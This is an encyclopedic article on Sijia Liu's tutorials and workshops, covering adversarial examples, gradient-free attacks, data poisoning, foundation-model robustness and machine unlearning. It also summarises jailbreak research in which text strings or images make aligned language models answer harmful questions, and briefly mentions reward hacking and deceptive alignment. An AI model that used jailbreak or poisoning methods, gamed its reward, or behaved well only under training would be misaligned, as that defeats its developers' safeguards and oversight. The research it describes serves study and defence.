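# Sijia Liu's tutorials and workshops on trustworthy and robust machine learning

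## The first tutorials and the methods they taught, 2019 to 2021

Sijia Liu is a computer scientist at Michigan State University who works on trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make models robust to attack, fair, private and open to inspection. Liu has taught tutorials at the main machine learning conferences since 2019 and organised workshops there, nearly always with colleagues. As the field changed, their topics shifted from attacks on image classifiers to machine unlearning, which removes chosen data or abilities from a trained model.

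Liu came to the subject from signal processing. He earned a PhD at Syracuse University in 2016, with a thesis on estimation from scattered sensors, and was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan until the end of 2017. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), he was a research staff member at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which MIT and IBM run together, from January 2018 to December 2020. He joined Michigan State in January 2021 and became an associate professor there in July 2025.

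### Tutorials and workshops

A conference tutorial is a lecture of a few hours that teaches a method to people outside the speciality. A workshop is a day or half-day of talks and posters on one theme, with its own organisers, invited speakers and call for papers. Both run alongside the main programme of a large conference. The conference's tutorial and workshop chairs choose from submitted proposals, and some conferences also invite tutorial speakers directly. Nobody referees a tutorial slide by slide, so a place on the programme is better evidence that people are interested in the subject than that what the speakers teach is correct.

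Workshop papers are peer reviewed but usually non-archival, meaning that they do not count as publications. Most conferences refuse work that has already appeared in formal proceedings, so publishing in an archival workshop would usually prevent authors from presenting the same work as a conference paper later. The organisers of a workshop at KDD, a large data mining conference, stated in their *Call for papers* (2021) that they would post accepted papers on a public website and that authors could submit a short version of a paper under review elsewhere. *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019), a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also had no official proceedings.

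### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Liu's first tutorials dealt with attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gets them wrong. For example, suppose a linear classifier multiplies three input numbers by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum is above zero. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the output is "yes". An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.5 lowers the score most by decreasing the numbers with positive weights and increasing the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The score falls to 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.1, and the output changes to "no".

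The drop equals the size of the change times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.5 × 1.0. A change of 0.5 is large, but the attacker has only three numbers to change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If the weights average 0.001 in size, changing each number by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moves the score by about 1.5, and nobody would see the difference. Deep networks are nonlinear, but close to a given input they behave roughly like linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists the slope of the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, along each input number.

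The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer fits the model to the worst inputs an attacker could make within a set limit:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and ε for the largest change allowed; E is the average over the data. This is a min-max problem, which means minimising over θ a loss that is maximised over δ. The trainer alternates between two steps. With θ fixed, the trainer looks for a damaging δ for each example in a batch, usually by taking several small steps up the gradient and bringing δ back within the limit whenever its size exceeds ε. The trainer then keeps these changes fixed and takes one ordinary step down the gradient in θ before moving to the next batch.

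In the linear case, the procedure rewards weights that limit how far an attacker can lower the score. Weights of (0.4, 0, 0) also give the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 0.4, but the same attacker can now lower it by only 0.2, so the label doesn't change. For a deep network, the inner search finds a strong attack, but there is no proof that it is the worst one, and each search step requires another pass through the network during training.

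Liu called min-max training a "well-recognized algorithmic foundation" for defence in his slides for Hsieh, Chen and colleagues' *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), a panel at a summer school in Taipei. He also described a weakness of the method: attacker and defender share one objective, so a model trained against one type of attack is hard to adapt to others. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, on the same panel, stated more bluntly that "all empirical defenses are vulnerable."

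### Optimising without gradients

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. Someone testing a commercial model from outside can only send inputs and read outputs. Zeroth-order optimisation gets around this by estimating gradients from function values alone. Chen and Liu taught the method in a four-hour tutorial, *KDD 2019 Tutorial on Zeroth Order Optimization and Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which they described as an introduction to both theory and applications. They taught an updated version, *Zeroth Order Optimization* (2020), at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2020. Liu had already given a tutorial talk on the same theme at the IEEE Big Data conference in 2018.

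The fullest written account from this period is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*. Its basic tool is an estimator that needs two function values:

gradient estimate = (d/μ) × [f(x + μu) − f(x)] × u

The function f takes d numbers as input, u is a random direction of length 1, and μ is a small step size. The change in f over a step of μ along u, divided by μ, gives a slope, and multiplying that slope by u gives the estimate its direction. The factor d compensates for measuring the slope in only one of d independent directions.

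For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with μ = 0.01, a step to the right gives a gradient estimate of (1.0201 − 1)/0.01 = 2.01, while the true gradient is 2. A step to the left gives 1.99, and the average of the two is exactly 2. A smaller step would bring each estimate closer to 2, but in a real system, noise swamps the difference between two nearly equal function values once μ gets too small.

A random direction can only be left or right when the input is one number, but with many numbers it is almost at right angles to the gradient, so most single estimates are poor. As the step μ approaches zero, the expected squared error approaches (d − 1) times the squared length of the true gradient, so shrinking μ further cannot remove it. Averaging over b directions divides this error by b, which is the d/b behaviour that Liu and colleagues give in the primer. For the image of 150,528 numbers, it would take about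 150,000 queries to get one estimate whose typical error is no larger than the gradient. That many queries would be enough to measure the slope along every coordinate in turn, which is more accurate. In practice, attackers use far fewer directions, take small steps and let the errors cancel over many steps.

The number of queries needed still grows with the dimension d, so the CVPR tutorial treated iteration complexity (how many steps) separately from query complexity (how many function values). Later theory has not removed this dependence in general. The bounds compared in *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order (Stochastic) Gradient Descent* (2026) are still of order d/ε queries to reach an error of ε.

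Even so, the method suited robustness testing better than the older gradient-free tools. In a common software library, the standard solver COBYLA handles at most 65,536 variables, fewer than one ImageNet picture contains. The tutorials also distinguished two kinds of access to a model. In a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each label, and the attacker can use those numbers directly in the estimator. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the top label. Most small changes to the input leave that label the same, so the attacker first has to construct a smoother function to optimise, such as the distance to the point where the label changes.

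In *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019, published at ICML 2020), Liu, Lu and colleagues combined the two methods the tutorials taught, min-max optimization and zeroth-order optimization. They replaced the gradients in the alternating min-max steps with zeroth-order estimates and proved an error bound of order 1/T + 1/b + d/q, where T is the number of iterations, b the number of examples in a batch, d the number of variables being optimized and q the number of random directions. Only the first term shrinks with more iterations, so the attacker can reduce the remaining error only by making more queries at each step.

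One of their tests was data poisoning, an attack on the training data rather than the finished model. The attacker added the same perturbation to 15% of the training examples for a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to maximize the training loss that the learner was trying to minimize. Neither side's gradients were available. Averaged over 10 runs, the attack cut test accuracy from 94% to below 70%, using batches of 100, five random directions and 50,000 iterations. The same algorithm with true gradients did about as well.

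The result is better evidence that the estimator works than that the attack is a practical threat. By the paper's formula, these settings require about 60 million evaluations of the loss on single examples, and the attacker can request the loss at any parameter values. Few companies would give an outsider that much access. The proof also assumes that the inner problem has a single, well-rounded peak, which is true for regularised logistic regression but generally not for training a deep network.

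### Where the optimisation line went

Liu objected that both sides share one objective in min-max training, and this led to bi-level optimisation. Here the defender minimises F(θ, δ*), where δ* is the attacker's best response under a separate objective G. Setting G = −F gives the min-max problem again. In a min-max problem, Danskin's theorem lets the trainer ignore how the attacker's best response shifts as θ changes when computing the gradient. With two separate objectives, the gradient has to include that shift, and computing it usually takes second derivatives. Liu's own list, *Talks & Workshops*, includes tutorials on bi-level optimisation at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI and at MLSP, a signal processing meeting, both in 2023.

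Zeroth-order methods returned at AAAI in 2024, this time as a way to save memory. The outline in IBM Research's *Zeroth Order Machine Learning* has sessions on prompt learning and on fine-tuning foundation models, which are models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. People who fine-tune such a model can often compute its gradients, but doing so means holding the intermediate results of every layer in memory. A zeroth-order step only runs the model forwards, so it doesn't need to store them. The dependence on d, the number of parameters, seems to make this impractical for models with billions of parameters, but the 2020 primer had already described how that dependence can become logarithmic if only a few coordinates of the gradient matter. One has to test how far a given model meets that condition.

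### The KDD workshops and the Rising Star Award

The workshops developed alongside the tutorials and involved much the same people. Chen and Liu had co-chaired a workshop on signal processing for adversarial machine learning in 2018. The first workshop on Adversarial Learning Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining (AdvML) took place at KDD in 2019. Its *Call for papers* (2019) covered any "learning with adversary", including attacks, defences and generative models that learn by competing with a second network. The invited talks at AdvML (2019) dealt with attacks on graph neural networks, privacy in finance and attacks on sequential decisions. There was also a malware contest, in which entrants either disguised malicious programs or built detectors to catch them. A Delft team won both tracks, according to TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*.

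Liu was one of several co-organisers of these meetings. The programmes of KDD (2020) and AdvML (2021) list the same four people: Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Bo Li and Liu. The evidence for 2019 is weaker. Liu claims the role in his 2021 curriculum vitae and in the biography for the CVPR tutorial, but the biographies for the KDD tutorial, written that same summer, credit it only to Chen. An omission from a short biography proves little, and Liu's later accounts are consistent with each other.

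In 2021 the workshop added the AdvML Rising Star Award for senior doctoral students and recent PhDs. The MIT-IBM lab funded two awards of $500 each. Applicants had to submit a research statement, a five-minute video and two letters of recommendation, and winners had to give a 30-minute talk. Chen handled enquiries, and there is no record that Liu in particular created the award.

One of the first winners used the talk to ask whether the field's research mattered. The speaker argued that attacks on learning systems did not seem to occur in the wild because academics assumed attackers who were unrealistically strong or weak. The 2020 poisoning test is a fairly good example of an attacker that is too strong, since it had unrestricted access to the training loss.

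New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers), a separate series from the KDD workshops, began in 2022. In *Sijia Liu*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences credits Liu with founding the series but places it at "ICML/NeurIPS 2021–2024". *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), by the series' organisers, counts only two earlier workshops, in 2022 and 2023. The KDD workshops do not explain the 2021 date, because they began in 2019 at a different conference, and AdvML (2022) still met separately at KDD that August, a few weeks after the first AdvML-Frontiers. A more likely source of the confusion is the Rising Star Award, which began in 2021 and which AdvML-Frontiers later took over, but this is a guess.

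## Robustness of foundation models in the 2022 workshop and tutorial

The first AdvML-Frontiers workshop took place at ICML in Baltimore on 22 July 2022. Liu and Chen organised it with Dongxiao Zhu, Eric Wong, Kathrin Grosse, Hima Lakkaraju and Sanmi Koyejo. Their call for papers, in AdvML Frontiers' *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), presented adversarial methods as a tool as well as a threat, because the techniques used to trick a model can also make it more robust, easier to explain and fairer.

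Six of the eight keynote speakers appeared by video. Joel Dapello of Harvard discussed what the primate brain can teach about recognising objects, and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon talked about robots that work alongside people. The organisers accepted seven papers for a "Blue Sky" track, which took proposals of at most two pages and did not require results. The best paper award went to *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects*, which deals with people who change their behaviour in response to a model, as loan applicants might once they learn how a lender scores them. These people need not be attackers in the usual sense. Judging by their titles, most of the 42 posters were about attacks and defences.

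### Making a model costly to misuse

One poster applied adversarial methods to foundation models. These models are trained mostly on unlabelled data, and adapting one takes far less data than training one from scratch. Jia, Hongbin Liu and Gong (2021) compared a foundation model to an operating system in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*. Everyone who builds on the model inherits its flaws, and anyone who downloads it can adapt it for harmful purposes.

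Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to take away that second advantage. Existing safeguards do little once the model's parameters are public: a user can delete an output filter in seconds and can undo safety training by fine-tuning, that is, by training the model a little further. Henderson and colleagues wanted a released model to be no better a starting point for a harmful task than a randomly initialised one. They measured this as

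advantage = best score from the released model − best score from a random model

after fine-tuning both on the same few examples, with the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The defender wants this number to be zero or less for the harmful task.

During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the harmful task for K steps. The trainer then adjusts the original parameters θ to solve

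min over θ of [ desired-task loss(θ) − average over k of harmful-task loss(θ after k attacker steps) ]

so that the attacker still does badly after fine-tuning. As in adversarial training, the defender plans against an attacker's response, but this attacker changes the parameters and not the input. There is a catch with yes-or-no tasks. The easiest way to maximise the loss is to make the model give the wrong answer every time, and an attacker could then simply reverse its answers. The method therefore corrects the simulated attacker's outputs before computing the loss.

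The test used short professional biographies and BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. Henderson and colleagues had to replace the pronouns with "they" because even a randomly initialized model could otherwise learn gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left almost nothing to block. After 50,000 training steps, fine-tuning the blocked model on gender worked about as well as fine-tuning a randomly initialized one, however many examples the attacker had. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect. Simulating 16 attacker steps was enough, although the attackers in the test took up to 1,000.

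The attackers in this test had some advantage because they could tune their settings on the evaluation data. But they used only ordinary fine-tuning, and the defender had examples of the exact task to block. Henderson and colleagues left the study of larger models, related tasks and other adaptation methods for future work.

### Whether real attackers do this

In another poster, "Why do so?", Grosse and colleagues questioned how much attacks matter in practice. Grosse was one of the workshop's organisers, and a co-author, Battista Biggio, was a keynote speaker, so the doubts came from inside the field. A later version of the study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four had seen someone or something get around an AI system at work, but only five described an attack of a kind that the field studies. Three were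 evasion, meaning altered inputs, and in two of those the respondents doubted that it was deliberate. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job, without using any algorithm.

Practitioners who thought evasion was irrelevant to them mostly said that an attacker couldn't reach their data or that evasion didn't apply to their product. Seven doubted that anyone would bother to attack. The sample probably overstates awareness, since Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online groups for machine learning specialists, including one for a robustness toolkit. It may also understate the number of attacks, because people can only report the ones they notice. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards for Better Security* (2025) also puts the number of attacks well above what many practitioners are aware of.

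Grosse had presented the survey about a week before the workshop, at a seminar recorded in Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022). People from industry replied that "real attackers guess". Several participants then wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the best-known statement of this objection. They reviewed all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their experiments, 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only a fifth tested a real system.

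In their account of Facebook's spam defences, a post has to get past checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts and suspicious activity before a content classifier makes the final check. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. The automation check also stops anyone from sending many queries in a short time, as the zeroth-order attacks in Chen and Liu's earlier tutorials do to get information.

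Apruzzese and colleagues looked for direct evidence in the results of a commercial phishing-page detector, which marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. They looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used blurred logos, cropped images and altered company names, which attackers can produce without gradients. The researchers acknowledged that they could not be sure how attackers had made any given page. Their sample would also miss the most effective adversarial examples, because the detector would classify those pages as harmless with high confidence.

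They also questioned the usual practice of measuring an attack's effort by its number of queries. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winners needed only 320 queries, but it took two people 42 days. One person came third with 608 queries in 12 days. A criminal would probably prefer the third-place attack because it took less work.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection, where there is still no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients. The objection is weaker for foundation models. Henderson and colleagues mention that someone fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan and set it to post there. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, so that person computed gradients, but with respect to the model's parameters, not an input.

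### What worst-case tests measure

Defenders of the research reply that stopping criminals is only one reason for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two others, which are to find out how a system behaves in the worst case and to measure how far machines still differ from people. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for failures may find one quickly, and if a strong attacker can't, that is good evidence that chance won't produce one either.

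Programs that play the board game Go illustrate the difference between average and worst-case performance. On average they play far better than any human, yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes an adversary that beats them with a strategy humans can copy. The researchers trained a program until it never lost to that adversary, then trained the adversary further against the defended program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

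The result of a worst-case test depends on the strength of the attack. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a strong attack with full access gives an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The attack also gives a cautious estimate of robustness against attackers with less access, who should do no better.

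The reply works for papers that aim to measure a model's limits, but not for papers that claim to make a product secure. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that the reason for a study should determine how researchers test the defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already asked that security papers name at least one real system their attack applies to, which would be difficult for most of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed.

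### The NeurIPS tutorial

On 5 December 2022, Chen, Liu and Sayak Paul of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, taught an online tutorial called *Foundational Robustness of Foundation Models* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. According to its abstract, foundation models pose "unprecedented challenges" for robustness and privacy because of the volume of their training data and the complexity of their networks.

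The claim about data is plausible, since nobody can check billions of web pages for planted examples or private details. One paper that came out of the Dagstuhl seminar is titled *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. But more data can also help, though the abstract treats size only as a risk. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that extra unlabelled images made adversarial training more effective.

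After an introduction to foundation models and robustness, Chen taught *Deep dive on foundation models for computer vision* and Liu taught *Deep dive on foundation models for code*. Paul then led the *Hands-on Jupyter Notebook/Colab walkthrough*, using documents that mix text with runnable code. Chen closed with a panel of Alex Gittens, Bo Li, Celia Cintas, Hilde Kuehne and Payel Das. The abstract mentions privacy, but no lecture or notebook focused on it.

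The repository for *Foundational Robustness of Foundation Models* (Chen, Liu and Paul, 2022) includes a group of notebooks for examining vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and use "attention" weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. If a patch gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a patch 160 pixels away, its attention distance is 0 + 4.8 + 32 = 36.8 pixels. A low figure means that the network is using local detail.

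Other notebooks test how changes to the image affect the model. For a Fourier heat map, the tester adds a faint wave pattern of a single frequency to every test image, records the error rate, and repeats this for each frequency. The grid shows whether broad, smooth changes or fine-grained noise do more damage. Masking parts of the image shows how much the model depends on them. The gradient attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), the same repeated small steps that adversarial training uses.

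A PGD attack measures a network's accuracy under attack. An attention map shows where the network draws its information from, but it doesn't directly show whether an attacker could fool the network.

### From pre-training to fine-tuning

If a developer makes a foundation model robust, the people who adapt it want to keep that robustness without repeating adversarial training. Chen and Liu had worked on this problem with Fan and other colleagues in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021). Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to represent two altered copies of an image similarly, such as a crop and a recoloured version, while keeping different images apart. Robustness learned on this task can disappear when the network is adapted to a different one, such as classifying images.

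The AdvCL method makes two main changes. First, it perturbs the whole original image, rather than the altered copies as earlier methods did, and the network treats the result as another copy to match. Second, it groups the images into clusters and uses the cluster numbers as stand-in labels, so that pre-training is more like classification. It also adds a copy that keeps only the fine detail of the image.

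Fan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value. Linear fine-tuning freezes the network and trains only a simple classifier on top, without any attacks. Adversarial full fine-tuning applies adversarial training to the whole network. Auto-Attack, a standard set of attacks, is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

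| Pre-training method | Linear, PGD | Linear, Auto-Attack | Adversarial full, Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 44.4% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| AP-DPE | 18.2% | 16.1% | 48.1% |
| RoCL | 39.5% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| ACL | 42.9% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

The figures are accuracy under attack. With a frozen network, AdvCL beat the earlier label-free methods. It also beat adversarial training with labels, by 6 points under PGD but only 0.4 points under Auto-Attack. The choice of pre-training mattered much less once the user repeated adversarial training. AP-DPE, which had the lowest score with a frozen network, rose from 16.1% to 48.1% and came within 2 points of AdvCL.

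Most of AdvCL's gain came from attacking the original image, which raised accuracy under PGD attack from about 43% to 50%. The fine-detail copy added only 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract highlights it and doesn't mention the change to the attack. Fan and colleagues left out ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network on the grounds that it destroys robustness. This seriously limits their findings, because many users adapt models that way.

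By 2025 the evidence covered larger images and more kinds of model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared seven models pre-trained without labels with one trained on labels. None of the models had gone through adversarial training, so the comparison tested the robustness that ordinary pre-training gives. On ImageNet photographs, the best of the seven, MoCoV3, kept 40.5% accuracy under attack, against 34.5% for the model trained with labels. Three of the seven scored below 34.5%, however, so the advantage depends on the pre-training method. The advantage carried over to new datasets when the network stayed frozen, but narrowed considerably after full fine-tuning. In detecting people in photographs, MoCoV3 scored 18.5% under attack and the model trained with labels scored 18.0%.

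### Programs rewritten without changing what they do

Liu's part of the tutorial dealt with models that read computer programs, for instance to summarise a function or complete a line. To attack such a model, an attacker has to alter a program without changing its behaviour. Small numerical changes don't work, because altering one character can break a program. In a function that returns the largest number in a list, for example, the attacker could rename the variable "largest" to "file", or add a print statement in a branch that never runs. The function would still do the same thing, but a model that relies on names might now describe it as handling files.

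*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) found neural models of code highly vulnerable to attack. Liu then worked with Shashank Srikant, Una-May O'Reilly and others on *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021). Obfuscations are rewrites that programmers normally use to make code hard to read. Earlier attacks applied them without looking for the best combination, or optimised only a few kinds, such as new variable names and inserted print statements. Liu and his co-authors treated the attack as an optimisation problem over several kinds of rewrite at once.

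Liu, Srikant and O'Reilly also worked on a defence, *CLAWSAT* (2022), with Jinghan Jia, who wrote the tutorial's only notebook on attacking code models. It combines contrastive pre-training on code with adversarial training during fine-tuning, so the user has to train for robustness again after pre-training. Compared with ContraCode, an earlier contrastive method, it raised accuracy on Python and Java programs by about 6% in summarising code, 2% in completing it and 1% in spotting duplicates, and robustness by 9%, 3% and 1%. The benefit was clear only for summaries, the task where names in the code are most useful to a model.

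By 2024 researchers were trying similar attacks on large language models that write code. It is unclear how well the CLAWSAT defence would work on the coding models of 2026, because its tests used much smaller networks. The weakness may also matter less for a model that can run programs, since it can check what the code does regardless of variable names.

### The textbook

Chen and Liu later wrote a textbook for Springer, *Introduction to Foundation Models*. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists 18 chapters in three parts: fundamentals, advanced topics, and trust and safety. Like the tutorial, the book starts with the basics and covers vision transformers, but code models and adversarial examples don't appear in the chapter titles. The part on trust and safety covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), the risks of fine-tuning, watermarks, detecting AI-written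 text, and hidden triggers in image generators. Privacy had no lecture of its own in 2022, but the book has a chapter on privacy when prompting language models. Machine unlearning also has a chapter, under advanced topics rather than trust and safety.

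## From adversarial attacks to machine unlearning, 2023 and 2024

The second AdvML-Frontiers workshop met at ICML in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, and its programme had begun to include work on language models. One talk was *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. A poster dealt with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its trainers' measure without doing what they wanted. The "Blue Sky" talks included *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, co-written by Sanmi Koyejo, an organiser of the series. It addressed the worry that a model might behave well in training while pursuing other goals.

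Only six of the 79 posters in ICML's listing have language models, GPT or foundation models in their titles. Most of the others are about adversarial training, provable defences, poisoning and similar older subjects, and no title mentions unlearning. The title of one talk, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, is close to Liu's 2021 objection to giving attacker and defender a single shared objective.

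Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon gave a keynote called *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*. Kolter's group had found text strings that made open language models answer harmful questions, and the same strings often worked on closed models such as ChatGPT and Bard. This weakens the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients, since they can compute them on an open model and use the resulting strings against a closed one.

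The third workshop took place at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. The organisers focused it on large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They asked what adversarial methods mean for these models and how the models could improve those methods. The AdvML-Frontiers topic list now included machine unlearning, though only as an example under privacy. Eleni Triantafillou, who had taught a tutorial on unlearning with Liu that June, was a keynote speaker.

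Liu's tutorials changed faster than the workshops. His 2023 tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR, *Reverse Engineering of Deception (RED)*, was about whether a defender could do more than detect a suspicious input, and also use the traces in it to infer what the attacker knew and which tools they used. Yao, in a thesis from Liu's group, traces this idea to the US defence research agency DARPA. The tutorial covered attacks that fool models and generated images that fool people. For generated images, "model parsing" infers features of the generator from the pictures it made. Yao, Guo and colleagues, including Liu, later wrote a monograph on the subject. Knowing the source of an attack may help an investigator connect several incidents, but it doesn't make the attacked model more robust.

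At CVPR 2024, Liu taught the tutorial *Machine Unlearning in Computer Vision* with Yang Liu, Nathalie Baracaldo and Triantafillou. According to its abstract, the main reason for unlearning is cost. A developer may need to remove copyrighted pictures, personal data or stereotypes from a model, and retraining a foundation model each time is too expensive. The tutorial covered fine-tuning designed for unlearning and ways of finding the part of a network that needs to change. The speakers also stressed measures for verifying that unlearning had worked, which turned out to be the hardest part of the subject.

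### What it means to unlearn

Let D be the training set, D_f the forget set, and D_r the retain set, which is the rest of D. A developer has trained a model with parameters θ₀ on all of D. Retraining from scratch on D_r alone would give a model that was never trained on D_f. Unlearning starts from θ₀ and aims to produce a model like the retrained one with less computation. It is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would, and approximate if the probabilities are only close.

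Exact unlearning is easy for very simple models. A model that averages 2, 4 and 9 stores the number 5. Removing the 9 gives (3 × 5 − 9)/2 = 3, the same result as training on 2 and 4 alone. A neural network doesn't allow this kind of subtraction, because each training step starts from parameters that all the earlier examples have influenced.

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) describes SISA, a method that partly avoids the need for full retraining. The developer splits the data into N parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. Removing one example then requires retraining only one of the N models. With ten parts, this takes a tenth of the computation of full retraining, but removing a hundred scattered examples would almost certainly mean retraining all ten models, which saves nothing. Large models also depend on learning from all their data together.

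Most researchers therefore use approximate methods, which fine-tune the existing model for a few steps and offer no guarantee. In a 2023 NeurIPS contest, entrants had to make 512 unlearned copies of a small face-image network match 512 retrained ones. Ken Liu reports scores of about 0.19 for retraining, 0.12 for the winner and 0.06 for the simplest method, so the winner closed a little under half of the gap between the simplest method and retraining.

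Proving that a company has removed someone's data is harder still. Ken Liu explains that a model's weights may not be enough to prove even exact unlearning. Similarly, if a set of points lies exactly on a straight line, dropping one leaves the fitted line unchanged, so nobody can tell from the line whether that point was used. An auditor therefore has to examine how the developer trained the model or test how it behaves.

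### From data to knowledge

The fullest statement of Sijia Liu's view is a paper with 13 co-authors, Baracaldo and Yang Liu among them. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, write the usual objective as

min over θ of [ average forget loss(θ; x, y_f) + λ × average retain loss(θ; x, y) ]

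The first average runs over the forget set and the second over the retain set. For a language model, x is a prompt, y the normal answer, and y_f the answer the developer wants after unlearning. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective protects the model's other abilities, and at λ = 0 it doesn't protect them at all.

If y_f is a refusal, the model may start refusing harmless questions too. In a well-known experiment on the Harry Potter books, researchers instead replaced names with generic ones, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", but the model's output is then hard to tell from an ordinary error. Gradient ascent does not use y_f. It raises the loss on the original answer, and because this loss has no upper limit, training can continue until the model writes nonsense about everything. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) modifies the loss to make this collapse less likely, but the model's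 output can still be odd. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model that had unlearned a Harry Potter book with NPO continued a passage from it with a row of commas.

They also extend unlearning from data to abilities, such as answering questions about dangerous microbes. This makes the definition hard to apply, because the forget set can't be fully specified. A model may have learned about Harry Potter from the novels, fan forums or newspaper articles, and nobody can list every sentence that contributed. Without a complete forget set, there is no retrained model to compare with, even for a developer who could afford to train one. The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on invented authors. Since these authors appear in no earlier training data, researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without some of them and see what a model that never learned about them would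 output.

Liu and colleagues want developers to define the scope of unlearning, meaning which questions the model should no longer answer and which it still should, and then to test difficult cases on both sides. A model that has unlearned a fact should also fail to answer when the question is paraphrased, translated or split into steps. After unlearning economics, it should still answer questions about econometrics, though it isn't obvious where to set the boundary between the two.

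Another of their themes is the link between data and weights. If a developer can find the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge, changing only those should take less computation and do less damage to the model's other abilities. They contrast this with prompts and filters that only hide the knowledge. One study they cite found that such guardrails can match fine-tuning, but they expect attackers to bypass guardrails more easily. That is a good argument when the weights are public, since anyone can then remove a filter, but it is less convincing for a company that keeps its weights private and only has to control what users see.

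Changing a model's weights does not guarantee that it forgets. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, caused it to reproduce copyrighted text again. They therefore recommend testing unlearning with attacks, as researchers had long done with classifiers, and making it robust with adversarial training.

### Changing only the weights that matter

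Liu's group had already built a method that changes only selected weights. Chongyu Fan, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, start by computing the gradient of the forget loss at the original parameters. This shows how strongly each weight affects the model's performance on the forget set. They rank the weights by the absolute size of their gradients and select those at or above the median. If four weights have gradients of 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.02, the median size is 0.25, and the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). The new parameters are

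θ_new = θ₀ + mask × change

so only the first and third weights can move. To find the change, the trainer gives each image in the forget set a random wrong label and fine-tunes on these images, while a second term keeps the model accurate on the retain set.

The main test used a mid-sized network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with a random 10% of the training images as the forget set.

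| Method | Error on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on new images | Membership score | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.24% | 100.00% | 94.26% | 12.88% | 0 | 43.3 |
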